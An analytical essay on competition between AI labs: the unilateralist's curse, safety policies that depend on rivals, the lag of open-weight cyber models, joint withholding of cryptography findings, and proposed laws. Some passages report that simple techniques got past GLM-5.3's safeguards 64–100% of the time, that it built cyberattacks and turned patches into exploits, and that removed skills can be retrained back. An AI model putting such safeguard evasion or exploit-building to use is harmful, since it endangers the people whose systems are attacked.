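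The model has one race and one winner, whereas real labs launch new products every few months and can respond to one another's conduct. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but in reality a weaker lab's product can also do harm. Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that a disaster hurts the team that causes it as much as anyone. Most victims of a cyberattack or a cloned voice are strangers to the lab, so its incentive to be careful may be weaker than they assumed. On the other hand, some precautions, such as the labs' biology filters, slow a lab down only a little.

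### When one release is enough

Even if all labs wanted only to do good, they would still release too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several well-meaning agents who can each take some action alone. Each estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and each can make a mistake. If the action is harmful, one overly optimistic agent is enough to cause the harm.

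Let *p* be the probability that any one agent wrongly approves the action. If *N* agents judge independently, the probability that at least one of them acts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five labs each independently have a probability of 0.2 of judging a harmful release acceptable, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With three labs it is 49%, and with ten it is 89%. Even if all five labs improve their judgement enough to lower that probability to 0.05, the chance is still 23%.

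Safety culture can't always prevent a dangerous release. In the race model, labs take fewer risks when they care less about beating one another. But the unilateralist's curse can occur even when no lab is trying to beat the others, because four careful labs can't stop a fifth from releasing a capability after honestly misjudging the risk.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, hold a vote, or demand a higher expected benefit before acting. In one of the paper's examples, four agents do best if each acts only when its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. If each would otherwise act wrongly 20% of the time, this rule cuts the chance that at least one does so from 59% to about 12%.

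They also cite a case in which collective restraint worked. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference produced guidelines in February 1975. But when Salesforce published its text generator in 2019, its researchers cited evidence that voluntary moratoriums fail, so the historical record is mixed.

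Critics of the argument doubt that unilateral action is usually bad. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, relies on a concession by Bostrom and his colleagues that many unpopular acts by dissidents and inventors turned out well. Their examples include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. Bostrom and his colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every group of agents, because rational agents can allow for it.

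Labs break the model's assumptions too. They share tests and advisers, so their errors are not independent. If all five labs always made the same judgement, the chance of a harmful release would be 20% instead of 67%, and the real figure is probably somewhere in between. The model also assumes a release has the same value whichever lab makes it, but a hosted AI model with filters is much less dangerous than the same AI model released as open weights.

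The problem is also worse in practice than in the model, where one mistaken release does all the damage. Real labs judge a release by its marginal risk, so one lab's mistaken release makes the next one look less dangerous and can give other labs a reason to follow.

### Rules that depend on rivals

The labs' safety frameworks already account for less careful competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards under its framework after a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but only if OpenAI stays more protective than the rival and meets other conditions.

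A recent Chinese release shows how easy that requirement could be to meet. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. If OpenAI rated that model High, most of the restraint would have to come from OpenAI's other conditions, because almost any filter would be more protective than Zhipu's.

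Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser still. In the February 2025 version, the company described its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when the third version of its policy replaced the old promise to pause. It argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

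Some invented numbers help to judge this defence. Suppose a careful lab and a careless one are equally likely to build a powerful system first, and the system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if the careful lab builds it and a 70% chance if the careless one does. The overall risk is then 45%. It rises to 70% if the careful lab drops out, but also if that lab stays in and lowers its precautions to match its rival's. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason to stay in the race, but a much weaker reason to relax safeguards.

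The Future of Life Institute's criticism of weakened promises has merit, because a promise that depends on competitors fails when competition is fiercest, which is when others most need to rely on it. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview about six weeks after making the change, though no rule required it to. But without the promise, other labs have less reason to expect such restraint next time. A promise to pause if every leading rival did the same would avoid some of this difficulty, provided the labs could check on one another.

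### What a few months of restraint can achieve

Temporary restraint is useful if people use the time it gives them. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that restricting Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start, but that comparably capable models "have now arrived".

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had assessed GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so the head start lasted at most 163 days. That was shorter than Anthropic had expected in June, though one Chinese release doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

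A rival lab that keeps its model behind filters threatens the first lab's sales more than it threatens the public. GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's near-monopoly on the ability within weeks, but OpenAI hosted that model and could refuse requests or close accounts. GLM-5.3 did more to end the protection that Anthropic's restraint had provided, because anyone could download it.

Five months is enough time to repair many flaws but not to get every repair to users. Open-source maintainers were already struggling to keep up with Anthropic's reports in May. A repair can also help attackers, because open-source developers often publish corrected code before they send out the update, and anyone who compares it with the old code can see where the flaw was.

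In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases whose users had not yet received the fixes. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop. Finding more flaws during a head start therefore helps only if developers also ship the fixes quickly.

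In August, many companies thought organisations still had months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the two labs, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Some of the signatories sell security products, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which has nothing to sell, had warned of a similar window in May.

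A lab's restraint can also last because a competitor copies it. OpenAI came to restrict its strongest cyber models much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, while Anthropic planned a verification programme like OpenAI's. By autumn, either company was likely to release a new cyber model with tiered access, whichever launched first. This practice may outlast the original restriction, though it binds nobody outside the two companies.

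### How soon open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models set a rough limit on how long a closed lab's restriction can protect the public. Researchers have measured in several ways how far these models lag behind closed ones.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, most of 2025 | Best available | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | Best available | 4 to 7 months |
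| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

The Epoch figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared models on an index of hacking tests. In February the AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of six or seven months means that the best closed model can complete tasks about two and a half times as long as the best open-weight model can. This gives defenders with access to the closed model a real but short-lived advantage.

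The general lag is much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a broad index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. He noted that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. So when a closed lab holds back its best model, the measured lag shrinks even if open developers have made no progress.

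The hacking ability of Moonshot's models improved quickly. In July, the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American study, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as the same K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training.

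Moonshot also tried to limit the danger. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's launch announcement unusual for its frank account of how the company had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

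This is still restraint, because Moonshot gave up some performance before a release it could not undo. Developers that publish weights have few other ways to show restraint. But people who download the model can try to train the missing skill back into it, as OpenAI did with its own gpt-oss in testing.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Despite the reduction, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, and neither completed the hardest network the institute tried. Within five months of Mythos 5's launch, anyone with enough computing power could download a model that matched it on these tests.

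### Agreeing to withhold a discovery

The clearest case of two labs holding back together came on 5 December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. Neither would publish its methods or say exactly when it made its discoveries.

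The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards based on different mathematics, and planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

By acting together, the labs removed a pressure that had existed in April, because neither could win attention by publishing first. If each had decided independently, with a 20% chance of publishing, there would have been a 36% chance that at least one published. An agreement stops the more optimistic lab from deciding for both, though their shared judgement could still be wrong.

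This kind of restraint was also easier than delaying a product. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until people can repair it, and customers don't pay for a method of breaking encryption. The companies restricted access to their findings but did not promise to delay the models that had produced them. They also can't control other researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American labs are not the only ones, and others can learn from even a vague announcement that there is something to find.

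### Law as a way out of the race

A law could impose the same delay on every lab within its reach, which an agreement between two companies can't do. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request fits the race model, in which each team would prefer everyone to be more careful but loses by being careful alone.

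In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in November, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

The proposed 90-day wait is about as long as the general lag Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a lab that made no progress during it could lose most of its public lead over the best open model. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models, but the comparison suggests that American labs have little time to wait unless foreign developers also slow down.

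Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reviewed three proposals in Congress on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they treat competition differently:

| Proposal | Main effect on a race between labs |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
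| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before any lab releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and makes developers liable for some harm to third parties |

Requiring everyone's approval would do the most to stop one lab from gaining by launching early. Liability instead makes a lab pay for harm to strangers that it could otherwise ignore. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, nearly three times the lag Epoch measured in hacking.

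Labs that tried to arrange the same delay privately could violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to keep products off the market could clearly qualify. A safety motive may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The cryptography decision is probably easier to defend, because it concerns dangerous information instead of prices or products. Congress could remove much of the doubt by ordering a delay itself or exempting narrow safety agreements.

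David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised a different objection, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. A company with billions in revenue can afford evaluators and months of testing more easily than a start-up. If the rules also kept open-weight models off the American market, they would remove the leading labs' cheapest competitors.

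The objection is a good reason to apply such rules only to the most capable models and to keep companies from choosing their own examiners. It is less convincing as an explanation of everything Amodei asked for, because a power to block training would first affect the few frontier labs, including his own, and officials had already forced Anthropic's best model offline in June. But that episode also gives smaller and less favoured companies reason to worry, because the government never publicly explained why it restricted Anthropic's models and left GPT-5.5 on sale.
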